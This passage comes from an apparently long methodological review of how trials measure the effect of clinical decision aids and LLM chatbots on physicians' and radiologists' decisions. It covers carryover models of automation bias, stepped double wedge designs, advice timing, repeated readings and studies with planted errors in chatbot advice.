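where g is the change on seeing the aid for the first time, S is a running memory of earlier exposure, and β (beta), the carryover coefficient, sets how strongly that memory acts. S starts at 0. After each case it keeps a fraction m of its old value and moves the rest of the way towards 1 if the aid was visible, or towards 0 if it was hidden. With m at 0.9, a person who always has the aid reaches an S of 0.65 after ten cases and 0.88 after twenty, so a habit can form slowly, as it could not in Raji and Liu's exposure version.

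In the first model, growing automation bias, β is positive. People agree with the aid more and more, whether or not it is right.

In the second model, growing alert fatigue, β is negative and S moves towards 1 only when the aid was visible and wrong. Despite its name, the model is closer to Raji and Liu's low-trust version than to their capacity version, and it requires the same prompt feedback on errors.

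In the third model, growing calibration, people learn to tell good advice from bad. The model adds βS when the recommendation is right and subtracts it when the recommendation is wrong.

A case-level trial shows the aid on a share p of cases, so S settles at about p of the level it would reach in full deployment. The long-run bias comes entirely from that shortfall. If μ (mu) is the share of recommendations that are right, the bias in the estimated effect on correct decisions is:

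| Model | Long-run bias | With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −0.06 |
| Growing alert fatigue | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +0.012 |
| Growing calibration | −(1 − p)β | −0.10 |

To derive these numbers, let q be 0.6 and g be 0.1. Working alone, the physician matches the aid on 60% of cases. In full deployment, growing automation bias eventually raises this to 90%. Of every ten decisions she switches to match the aid, eight become right and two become wrong, a net gain of six. Thirty switches per 100 cases therefore produce 18 more correct decisions. In the trial S is only 0.5, so she matches the aid on 80% of cases, and the twenty switches produce 12 more correct decisions. The trial's estimate is therefore 0.12, while the true effect is 0.18.

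Under alert fatigue, S approaches 0.2 in full deployment, because the aid is wrong on a fifth of cases, and 0.1 in the trial. Agreement is 66% in deployment, with a gain of 3.6 points, and 68% in the trial, with a gain of 4.8. Under calibration, the physician in full deployment matches 90% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, for a gain of 26 points. In the trial she has learned half as much, so she matches 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, for a gain of 16 points.

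The trial halves the carryover in all three models. The estimate is too low in the first and third models, where carryover improves decisions, and too high in the second, where it makes them worse. The bias is largest in the calibration model because every change in agreement is in the right direction, so no bad switches offset the gain.

In the alert fatigue example, the trial overstates the true effect of 0.036 by only 0.012, but that is a third of the effect. It understates the effect under automation bias by the same proportion. The two coefficients are not really comparable, since a β of 0.2 changes agreement by 20 points in the first model and by only 4 in the second.

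Growing automation bias makes the physician better at her job in this model because her agreement with the aid is assumed to be unrelated to whether the aid is right. Under that assumption, nobody working alone can beat an aid that is right more than half the time. Real specialists sometimes can, and when they disagree with an aid they may have a good reason. If the aid were right in only 40% of the cases where the two disagreed, growing agreement would do harm, and the same calculation would give a bias of +0.02 instead of −0.06. Wang and Baiocchi also give overreliance as one explanation for a negative Δ, which fits poorly with their automation-bias model, where Δ is positive for any aid that beats chance.

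Agreement records can help distinguish the three models. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect on correct decisions by the effect on agreement, which gives the gain per decision that the aid changed. In the automation-bias example, this ratio is 0.6 both at first use (0.06/0.10) and after long use (0.18/0.30), so the physician yields to the aid more often but no more selectively. A ratio that rose with use would suggest that she was learning when to yield.

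The division is valid only if seeing a recommendation never causes anyone to decide against it. The calibration example violates this condition. After long use, the physician matches 50% of wrong recommendations, but would have matched 60% without seeing them. The ratio is then 0.26/0.22, an impossible 1.18 correct decisions gained per decision changed.

The formulas in the table describe long trials. If m is 0.9 and each person decides only 20 cases, the automation-bias trial gives an estimate of about 9 points. The true global effect at the twentieth case is 16 points, and it will eventually reach 18. The trial's average includes many early cases, which people decided before the habit had formed.

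To keep the algebra manageable, all three models also set λ to zero, which assumes that the aid does not change people's own skill. If it did, the unaided half of the trial would be a biased baseline. Suppose constant use lowered unaided accuracy by 4 points and half-time use lowered it by 2. The unaided cases in the trial would then be 2 points less accurate than the work of people who had never had the aid, and the estimated benefit would be 2 points higher. Greater damage to unaided judgment would raise the estimate further.

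### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people with each of the four histories. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, everyone starts without the treatment and groups begin it at staggered times, in random order. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that start with the aid and lose it at staggered times, one group that always has it and one that never does. They call the result a stepped double wedge. With four cases per person, it has eight groups:

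| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Physicians, of 100 | Role at case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | aid | aid | aid | aid | 15 | Always aided so far |
| Never | – | – | – | – | 18 | Never aided so far |
| Start at 2 | – | aid | aid | aid | 12 | Not used |
| Start at 3 | – | – | aid | aid | 13 | First aided now |
| Start at 4 | – | – | – | aid | 15 | Never aided so far |
| Stop at 2 | aid | – | – | – | 8 | Not used |
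| Stop at 3 | aid | aid | – | – | 9 | Just lost the aid |
| Stop at 4 | aid | aid | aid | – | 10 | Always aided so far |

At the third case, each effect is a difference between two average outcomes:

- τ: always aided so far, minus never aided so far
- δ: first aided now, minus never aided so far
- Δ: always aided so far, minus first aided now
- λ: just lost the aid, minus never aided so far

At the fourth case, the "Start at 4" group are now the newcomers, and the "Stop at 4" group are the people who have just lost the aid.

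The group sizes in the table come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, rounded to whole people. The formula minimizes the worst-case error, summed over all four effects and every case after the first, when the researcher knows nothing in advance about how outcomes will behave. This minimax method adapts a result by Basse and colleagues. The never-aided group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The stopping groups are small because, after losing the aid, they help estimate only λ.

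Every comparison is between people at the same point in the trial. If patients become sicker in winter, they do so in both groups, so the analyst doesn't need to model the season. This is an advantage over the usual analysis of stepped wedge trials, which relies on a statistical model of how the effect changes. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) showed that if an effect varies with the calendar date and the analyst assumes it varies with the length of exposure, or the reverse, the estimate can have the opposite sign from the true average effect, however large the trial.

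Taking something away from staff at random has precedents in hospitals. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* reports on two consecutive Australian trials. In the first, researchers removed weekend services such as physiotherapy from one ward a month, in random order. In the second, they introduced a newly developed weekend service ward by ward. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later reanalysis found evidence that the effect of the removal grew substantially from the third period onwards. An analysis that assumed a constant effect would have missed this growth.

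### What the design costs

A trial with T cases per person has 2T groups, so it needs at least 2T decision makers, and more if it uses the minimax group sizes. With 20 cases, it needs at least 40 physicians, one per group. A hospital could make each step a week instead of a case, but "first exposure" would then mean a whole week of use.

Much of the data also goes unused. To estimate τ in the trial above, researchers can use data from 80 of the 100 physicians at the second case, 58 at the third and 33 at the fourth. The sample is therefore smallest after the longest exposure, when the estimate is usually most relevant to a hospital.

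Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to find out when the double wedge is worth this. They compared the total error in τ, averaged over the trial, combining bias with random variation. The table gives the approximate number of decision makers above which the double wedge had the smaller total error:

| Size of the carryover coefficient | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
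| 0.05 | 3,678 | Never in the simulations | 1,247 |
| 0.1 | 833 | Never in the simulations | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Always in the simulations |

Under automation bias, halving the carryover more than quadruples the number required. This is because half the bias contributes only a quarter as much to the squared error, so the double wedge has to reduce its random variation much further before it has the lower total error.

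These numbers are discouraging, since the median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision makers. At that size, case-level randomization, though biased, usually gives a closer estimate of τ than the double wedge does. The double wedge does even worse when physicians differ a lot in how often they would match the aid without seeing it. The same is true of any trial that compares different people.

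Case-level trials also have two drawbacks that total error does not measure. Researchers cannot detect the bias from the trial's results, and they cannot estimate δ, Δ or λ without assuming a particular form for how behaviour changes.

If a hospital wants to estimate only τ, plain decision-maker-level randomization is better than the double wedge. Like the double wedge, it is unbiased, and all 100 physicians contribute to the estimate at every case. Wang and Baiocchi recommend considering it when decision makers are few, and keeping the double wedge for larger trials in which a pilot or staff reports give reason to expect behaviour to change.

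Research on ordinary stepped wedge trials is consistent with this. Kenny and colleagues calculated that allowing the effect to vary with exposure commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often much larger. Extending the trial at the end adds little precision. For long-term effects, they suggest considering two parallel groups instead. Their multipliers may not apply to the double wedge, because it keeps a never-aided group to the end, whereas everyone in an ordinary stepped wedge eventually gets the treatment.

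The definitions require four histories at any one case, and the remaining groups are needed only to measure the effects at every step. A researcher who needs the four effects only at the last step could therefore use four groups: always aided, never aided, aided only at the last step, and aided at every step but the last. Before the last step, every physician contributes to the estimate of τ. With 89 physicians, each group would have about 22, which is still too few to detect a small skilling effect but much better than spreading them over 40 groups.

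### Where the assumptions fail

The design assumes that physicians do not influence one another, which is doubtful on a shared ward. A physician who has just lost the aid may ask a colleague who still has it what it recommends, or hear from that colleague that it is unreliable. Physicians may also compete for the same intensive-care beds. In such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to the different schedules. The minimum of 2T then applies to sites, so a trial with 20 steps would need at least 40 hospitals.

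The trial also assumes that physicians do not react to future treatments. Basse and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if people know their future treatments. A physician who knows that she will lose the aid next week may start practising without it, and the trial would then underestimate how much skill she would lose if the aid were withdrawn unexpectedly.

Even a well-run double wedge measures effects only up to its last step. If habits take a year to settle, a three-month trial captures only their early development. Basse and colleagues suggest checking that the immediate effect is stable over time and then extrapolating the habituation effect, but they leave the method for future work. Wang and Baiocchi do not attempt long-term estimates, because these need either strong assumptions or very large samples.

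Finally, the framework covers an aid that gives one discrete recommendation, such as "admit" or "send home", and that stays the same throughout the trial. A chatbot built on a large language model writes free text that depends on the user's question, and it may adapt as it stores information about that user. Researchers could still compare physicians who always have the chatbot with physicians who never do. But if the chatbot adapts, a physician who has used it for 49 cases would have a different chatbot at the fiftieth case from a physician using it for the first time. The difference between the two physicians, which is supposed to be Δ, would reflect both what the experienced physician had learned about the chatbot and what the chatbot had stored about her.

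## Experiments on when advice appears and whether cases are seen twice

The models in the last two sections follow a decision maker from case to case, but they treat each case as a single step in which she sees the recommendation and decides. An experimenter also has to choose whether to show the advice with the case or only after the person has recorded an answer. The experimenter can also have the same person decide the same cases twice, once with the aid and once without.

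The anchor is the aid's answer when the advice comes with the case, and people's own answer when they must respond before seeing the advice. When people see the same case in two sessions, the anchor in the second is whatever they remember from the first, which may be their own answer or, if the first session was aided, the aid's.

Researchers often require a first answer because they need it to measure reliance. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that all required one. But asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice.

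### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The aid gave a probability for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. In the one-step workflow, 11 radiologists saw the image and the aid's output together. In the two-step workflow, 8 radiologists recorded their diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise. The correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 experts who had read the images earlier.

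Final diagnoses matched the aid on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group (p = 0.04). The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, and neither the aid nor the radiologists marked them. When the aid flagged a finding, the one-step group marked it present 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%.

The one-step group agreed more with the aid whether it was right or wrong. For the findings on which experts seldom disagree, the rates of agreement were:

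| Aid's output | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 38% | 34% |

The figures for wrong output have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the gap between them could be chance. If the measured differences are real, showing the advice at once raises accuracy by 2 points when the aid is right and lowers it by 4 when the aid is wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the aid is right more than two thirds of the time. This aid was right on 94% of all findings, and the one-step group was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%. With enough planted errors, an experiment would find the one-step group less accurate.

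The extra agreement came mostly from minor findings. When the aid flagged a finding that needs no urgent care, the one-step group marked it 76% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For critical findings the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but their explanation, that radiologists put more effort into diagnoses that matter, is plausible.

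The chance of marking a finding also jumped at the 60% threshold, where the red flag appears, by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group. The two-step radiologists had made nearly all their diagnoses before they saw any flag, so something else probably caused part of their jump, such as findings above the threshold being easier to see. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of the flag's extra effect in the one-step workflow than 24 points.

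The two-step group hardly used the aid, changing only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses. When their first answer conflicted with the aid, these radiologists revised it about 5% of the time, a responsiveness of 0.05. They may have anchored on their own answers, or they may have been unwilling to reopen finished work. Fogliato and colleagues think interruption best explains the group's dissatisfaction, and in their timing data the group often spent very little time on the aid's output.

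Radiologists could also say that they would ask a colleague about a finding. When they marked something that the aid had not flagged, the one-step group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the aid both marked a finding, the rates were 1% for the one-step group and 3% for the two-step group. This suggests that the one-step group doubted a finding more when the aid had not flagged it and felt reassured when it had. However, the standard errors are large, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

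The one-step group rated the aid as useful on 36% of images and the two-step group on 17% (p = 0.11). This gap was less than 10 percentage points over the first five images and reached about 30 over the last five, so a shorter experiment might have missed it. The two-step group also rated the aid lower for speed (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), although its median time per image was 139 seconds, against 152 for the one-step group.

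### Making people decide first

Fogliato and colleagues tested on experts an idea that others had tried on lay people. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before they accept advice. Examples include requiring a first answer, showing advice only on request, and delaying the advice. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, participants who had to answer first relied less on wrong advice. Forcing functions also took more time and made people less willing to work with the aid.

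Other early results were weaker. Green and Chen (2019) found that requiring participants to make a prediction before seeing the advice improved accuracy only marginally, and Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

More recently, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4, a large language model. Twenty-seven could consult the model from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and received its analysis.

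Blinded graders gave the early-advice group an average score of 85% and the late-advice group 82%. The adjusted difference was 3 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the experiment doesn't show which order is better overall. The early-advice group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, but this was one of several secondary outcomes.

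These physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Of nearly 150 cases, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after the advice and fell in 12. A written case has many parts, so these numbers are not directly comparable with revisions of a single finding. Still, people evidently can revise an answer after recording it. The software may have encouraged revision by listing the points on which the physician and the model disagreed and commenting on both views. Physicians then had to choose whether to revise or keep each answer, whereas keeping the first answer took no effort in the veterinary study.

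Requiring a first answer can also change the advice when the aid is a chatbot. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. If so, the two groups were not using the same aid. The late-advice group also received a comparison of the physician's and the chatbot's views automatically, while for the early-advice group it was optional. The 3-point difference therefore does not isolate the effect of the order.

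### Estimating tumour cells twice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separated the first answer and the advice by two weeks, rather than by minutes as in the experiments above. In the first round, 28 pathology experts worked alone to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. In the second, they saw the same images with predictions from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round, so the study had a two-by-two design that varied the aid and time pressure.

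| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, aided (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance ratio | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on the aid's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
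| Regression weight on the expert's unaided estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common form of DNA sequencing needs. In 38 of the 560 aided decisions (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the aid was wrong. In another 29 decisions, experts corrected a wrong estimate when the aid was right.

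The 7% is a share of all aided decisions, including those where the aid was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must be higher among decisions where wrong advice could have overturned a right answer. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any advice. An expert who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later, which crosses the threshold. The study had no group that read the images twice unaided, so we can't tell how often this happens.

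Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence on severity is weak. The two averages, 19.4 and 27.8, each come from 19 decisions with widely varying values, so they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

### When a shift towards the aid is an error

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used a reliance ratio:

reliance ratio = change in estimate / (change in estimate + remaining distance to the aid)

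The change is the absolute difference between the unaided and aided estimates, and the remaining distance is the absolute difference between the aided estimate and the aid's prediction. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% alone, the aid predicts 60%, and her aided estimate is 50%. She has moved 10 points and is still 10 points from the aid's prediction, so her ratio is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Ignoring the aid would give 0 and copying it would give 1.

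If 55% of the cells are tumour cells, revising her estimate reduced her error from 15 points to 5, but if 35% are, it increased her error from 5 points to 15. The ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the revision made her estimate more accurate.

Like the emergency physician, a pathologist should be judged by whether she made the best use of what she knew. If she and the aid are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is halfway between their two estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a shift of about 50% towards the advice as rational, and other research in which people typically shifted only about 30%. In their own study, the average ratio was 0.51, or about halfway. By that standard the pathologists used the advice sensibly, though Rosbach and colleagues present the figure as moderate anchoring. They also found that the experts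 shifted towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates, though less strongly. But an expert who can't always recognize a bad prediction will do that even if she weighs advice perfectly.

The ratio is also a flawed measure of influence. If the pathologist had moved away from the aid, from 40% to 30%, her ratio would be 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, as if she had partly followed it. If the aid had also predicted 40%, any change would give 0.5. Since few people give the same estimate twice, the average ratio would be above zero even if nobody looked at the advice.

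Rosbach and colleagues support the ratio with a regression that predicts the aided estimate from the unaided estimate and the aid's prediction. Over all images, the weights were 0.55 for the unaided estimate and 0.44 for the aid's prediction. The aid's prediction can have a positive weight even if it influences no one, because it contains information about the true percentage that a single noisy human estimate lacks. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and every estimate, human or machine, has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The regression would give each predictor a weight of about 0.42 even if the pathologists ignored the aid.

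Real pathologists probably repeat some of their own errors from one reading to the next, which would lower the aid's weight in this example. So the advice may well have mattered, but the regression can't show how much. The same problem affects the comparison under time pressure. Experts' unaided estimates were less accurate when they had ten seconds, and the regression will give a less accurate first estimate less weight and the aid's prediction more, whether or not people rely on the aid more.

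### Memory, practice and the order of sessions

Rosbach and colleagues used a common kind of reading study, in which the same people read the same cases with and without the aid. This makes the comparison more precise because it removes differences in reader skill and case difficulty.

The drawback of showing cases twice is that practice and memory can affect the results. Readers may improve because they have done the task before. Carryover can also occur if a reader who first saw a case with the aid recalls its answer in the unaided reading.

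Researchers have two main ways to limit memory and order effects when readers see the same cases twice. A washout period is a gap between sessions that is long enough for readers to forget the cases. In a crossover design, half the readers start with the aid and half without it, so that neither condition always comes second.

A crossover design removes the effect of practice, but not the effect of remembered advice. Suppose the aid raises accuracy from 74% to 80%, and practice adds 2 points in the second session. Readers who start unaided score 74% and then 82%, an apparent benefit of 8 points. Readers who start with the aid score 80% and then 76%, an apparent benefit of 4 points. The average is the correct benefit, 6 points. Now suppose that readers who start with the aid also remember enough of its answers to gain 3 points in the unaided session. They score 80% and then 79%, an apparent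 benefit of 1 point, and the average falls to 4.5 points. Only a longer gap between sessions or new cases would fix this error.

Published studies combine these defences in different ways:

- *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* had three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice, with the order balanced but no formal washout. This leaves remembered advice as a possible source of bias.
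- *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Decision Aids to Reduce Workload and Enhance Efficiency*, on thyroid nodules, had a four-week washout but no crossover. Its authors acknowledge that a crossover would have reduced recall bias.
- *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* had radiologists read the same 90 X-rays under four conditions at least a month apart. The unaided session always came first, so that no advice could contaminate it.

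Putting the unaided session first, as Rosbach and colleagues also did, protects the baseline from carryover. But participants are then more practiced in every later session, and the analyst will credit the resulting improvement to the aid. In the pathology study, the average error fell by 1.8 points without a time limit and 3.1 points with one. Two rounds of practice alone may have produced some of that reduction.

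### One task, three designs

These concerns would matter less if different designs produced the same results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with three designs on one task. Their 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system and gave the probability of each possible abnormality. The AI assistance came from a published model that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. There were four conditions, since radiologists read cases with or without the AI assistance and with or without the patient's clinical history.

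In the read-once design, 159 radiologists each saw 60 patients, 15 under each condition, in random order and without repeats. In the four-session design, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that each patient eventually appeared under every condition. In the unaided-then-aided design, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the aid and then the same 50 with it.

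The next table shows how far the aid moved radiologists' probabilities towards its own in each design, and how much it changed their average error, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Both effects are in percentage points.

| Design | Shift towards the aid | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Read once | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Four sessions: first | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| Four sessions: second | 3.3 | −0.2 |
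| Four sessions: third | 3.8 | +0.5 |
| Four sessions: fourth | 3.0 | +0.7 |
| Unaided, then aided | 4.6 | +0.2 |

The estimates agree well. In every design, radiologists moved towards the aid and their average error changed little. Statistical tests found no significant differences between designs or sessions (p = 0.61 for the shift and 0.92 for the error). However, the designs used different people, and the four-session radiologists all came from one Vietnamese healthcare system. The tests could also have missed differences of about a point and a half in the shift, which is more than a third of the effect.

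The washout seems to have worked. In the second session of the four-session design, radiologists moved towards the aid's prediction if they could see it then, but not if they had seen it only in the first session.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested for carryover between different patients by using only the first condition each radiologist worked in under the read-once and four-session designs. Radiologists who started without the aid had not yet used it in the experiment. The shift was again 4.0 points, but with a standard error of 1.3 instead of 0.3. The estimate for the error was +1.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is too imprecise to rule out carryover large enough to matter. All the radiologists had studied 50 example images with the aid's predictions before they started, so they may have learned something about the aid in training that no comparison between the conditions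 could detect.

Speed did depend on the order of sessions. In the four-session design, radiologists took about 45 seconds less per patient in the second session than in the first. The aid itself made them a few seconds slower. If the researchers had run an unaided session followed by an aided one, as many reading studies do, they might have reported that the aid saved about 40 seconds per patient. They avoided this error by randomizing the order, and they left the unaided-then-aided design out of their time analysis.

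Unlike the read-once design, repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues compare a radiologist's aided and unaided probabilities for the same patient. From this they estimated how much weight she gave the aid, and compared it with the weight an ideal reasoner would give. They concluded that radiologists gave the aid too little weight. In one set of estimates, it was about a quarter of what would be right if the aid's evidence were independent of their own. The evidence was not independent, because both came partly from the same X-ray, and radiologists did not allow for that either. As a result, the aid helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pathologists' shift looked like anchoring because Rosbach and colleagues compared it with no shift at all, but a shift can still be smaller than ideal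 reasoning would require.

The best design therefore depends on what a researcher wants to measure. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses these data to study one-off decisions, so it keeps only the read-once design.

### What a required first answer does to the measured effect

Radiologists who read each case first without the aid and then with it moved towards its advice at least as much as those who saw each patient once. The two-step veterinary radiologists barely moved, although they too had answered before seeing the advice. The difference may be because Agarwal and colleagues asked for a complete second reading, whereas Fogliato and colleagues let people leave their first diagnoses as they were. If so, the size of the effect depends on how the software handles the first answer as well as on whether it requires one.

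The veterinary data allow an estimate of how large the difference can be. Before seeing the output, the two-step group agreed with the aid on just over 88% of findings. If the one-step group would have agreed equally often without the aid, its final agreement of 91% implies that it adopted the aid's answer on about a fifth of the contested findings, a responsiveness of about 0.2, compared with 0.05 in the two-step group. The estimate is crude because it rests on rounded percentages and two small groups. At these rates, the emergency physician in the first section, who disagreed with her aid on 20 of every 100 patients, would admit four additional patients if she saw the advice immediately and one if she had to give her own answer first.

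In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Early advice raised scores by 9.8 points and late advice by 6.8, compared with conventional resources alone, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

A trial that requires participants to answer before they see the advice estimates the aid's effect on people who have already committed to an answer. This estimate suits a hospital that will require a first answer in daily use. A hospital that plans to show the advice with the case can use the estimate only if it has evidence that the timing of the advice makes little difference for that task.

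Even for the two-step workflow, the change from first to final answer is an imperfect measure of the effect of having the aid. Carryover from earlier X-rays may already have shaped a radiologist's first answers, and she may take less care over them when she knows that help is coming. A separate group that never sees the aid would provide a clean baseline. Researchers who plan to show advice immediately, but also want to know who changed their minds, could require first answers from a random subset of decision makers. Comparing that subset's final decisions with everyone else's would show how much asking for a first answer affected them.

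## Experiments on the aid's errors and the mix of cases

Seeing the advice together with the X-ray slightly helped the veterinary radiologists because their aid was rarely wrong. In many experiments, researchers plant errors in the aid's advice and decide how many there are and when they appear. They also tell participants an accuracy figure for the aid and pick cases so that the disease is more common than in practice. Each choice can change how much people rely on the aid. Even if reliance stays the same, the share of errors and the mix of cases change the average result, because they change how much each kind of case counts toward it.

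### Arithmetic and reliance

Suppose an aid raises a physician's accuracy by 10 percentage points when its advice is right and lowers it by 25 points when its advice is wrong. If half the advice in a trial is wrong, the average effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5 points. If a tenth is wrong, the effect is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 25 = +6.5 points. The aid appears harmful in the first trial and helpful in the second, although the physician responds to each kind of advice the same way in both. The effect is zero when about 29% of the advice is wrong.

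Physicians may also react to the errors. Suppose that seeing so much bad advice makes them wary, so they follow the aid half as often, and the gain and the loss are both halved:

| Reliance | Half the advice wrong | A tenth of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full (+10 when right, −25 when wrong) | −7.5 | +6.5 |
| Halved (+5 when right, −12.5 when wrong) | −3.75 | +3.25 |

A trial in which half the advice is wrong would now find an effect of −3.75 points. If the researchers report the effects of right and wrong advice separately, a hospital whose aid errs a tenth of the time can reweight them and will get +3.25. This is still too low, because it assumes that staff rely on the aid as little as they did in the trial, where frequent errors made them wary. The hospital's staff would rarely see an error and so have no reason to become wary, and the true effect there would be +6.5.

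The aid's error rate can also affect which of two displays looks better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the aid was designed to be right in 75% of cases. Team accuracy was therefore 0.75 times the share of right advice that people followed, plus 0.25 times the share of wrong advice that they overrode. The displays differed in how often people followed the advice, but not in how well people told good advice from bad. Overriding the aid was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, which favours displays that encourage agreement. If the aid were usually wrong, the same behaviour could reverse the ranking.

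### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 of the physicians, and left the recommendations unchanged for the rest. The trial record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

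Blinded graders gave the physicians with unchanged recommendations an average of 84.9%, and those with planted errors 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the reported effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because a statistical model adjusted for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily make one group more experienced, for example. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the group with planted errors presumably had some advantage that hid part of the harm. The abstract does not list the variables in the model, so it is safest to say that the errors lowered scores by about 12 to 14 points. Adjustment also widened the gap for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

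Both figures are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, an adjusted average difference of 14 points implies a loss of 28 points per flawed case. If only one case in ten were flawed, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average by 2.8 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors had no effect on the rest, the physicians who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case.

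The marking scheme also affects the size of the loss. In the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best first-choice diagnosis earned 2 points. In the record that MedPath reproduces, it earned 18, while each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list and each correct supporting finding still earned 1. A planted wrong diagnosis mainly harms the first choice, so the heavier weight probably makes the errors look more damaging.

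The researchers assigned the errors at random, so the trial is good evidence that physicians with this training are susceptible to them. It is weaker evidence that the physicians reasoned badly, since deferring to a tool that has proved reliable can be sensible.

The trial's registration shows that both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether physicians do better or worse with it than without it. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk abstract by the trial's principal investigator, describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT.

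The same team had already made the missing comparison. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training used conventional resources, and some also had an unaltered chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. However, the two trials do not share a scale. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in this trial and 84.9% in the other, so the cases, the marking or the participants must have differed. The chatbot may still help when half its advice contains planted errors, but subtracting the other trial's 14 points from 27.5 does not show that it would.

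The benefit of an unaltered chatbot also varies widely between trials. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared the same two conditions among 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians who already score 74% have much less room to improve than those who score 43%.

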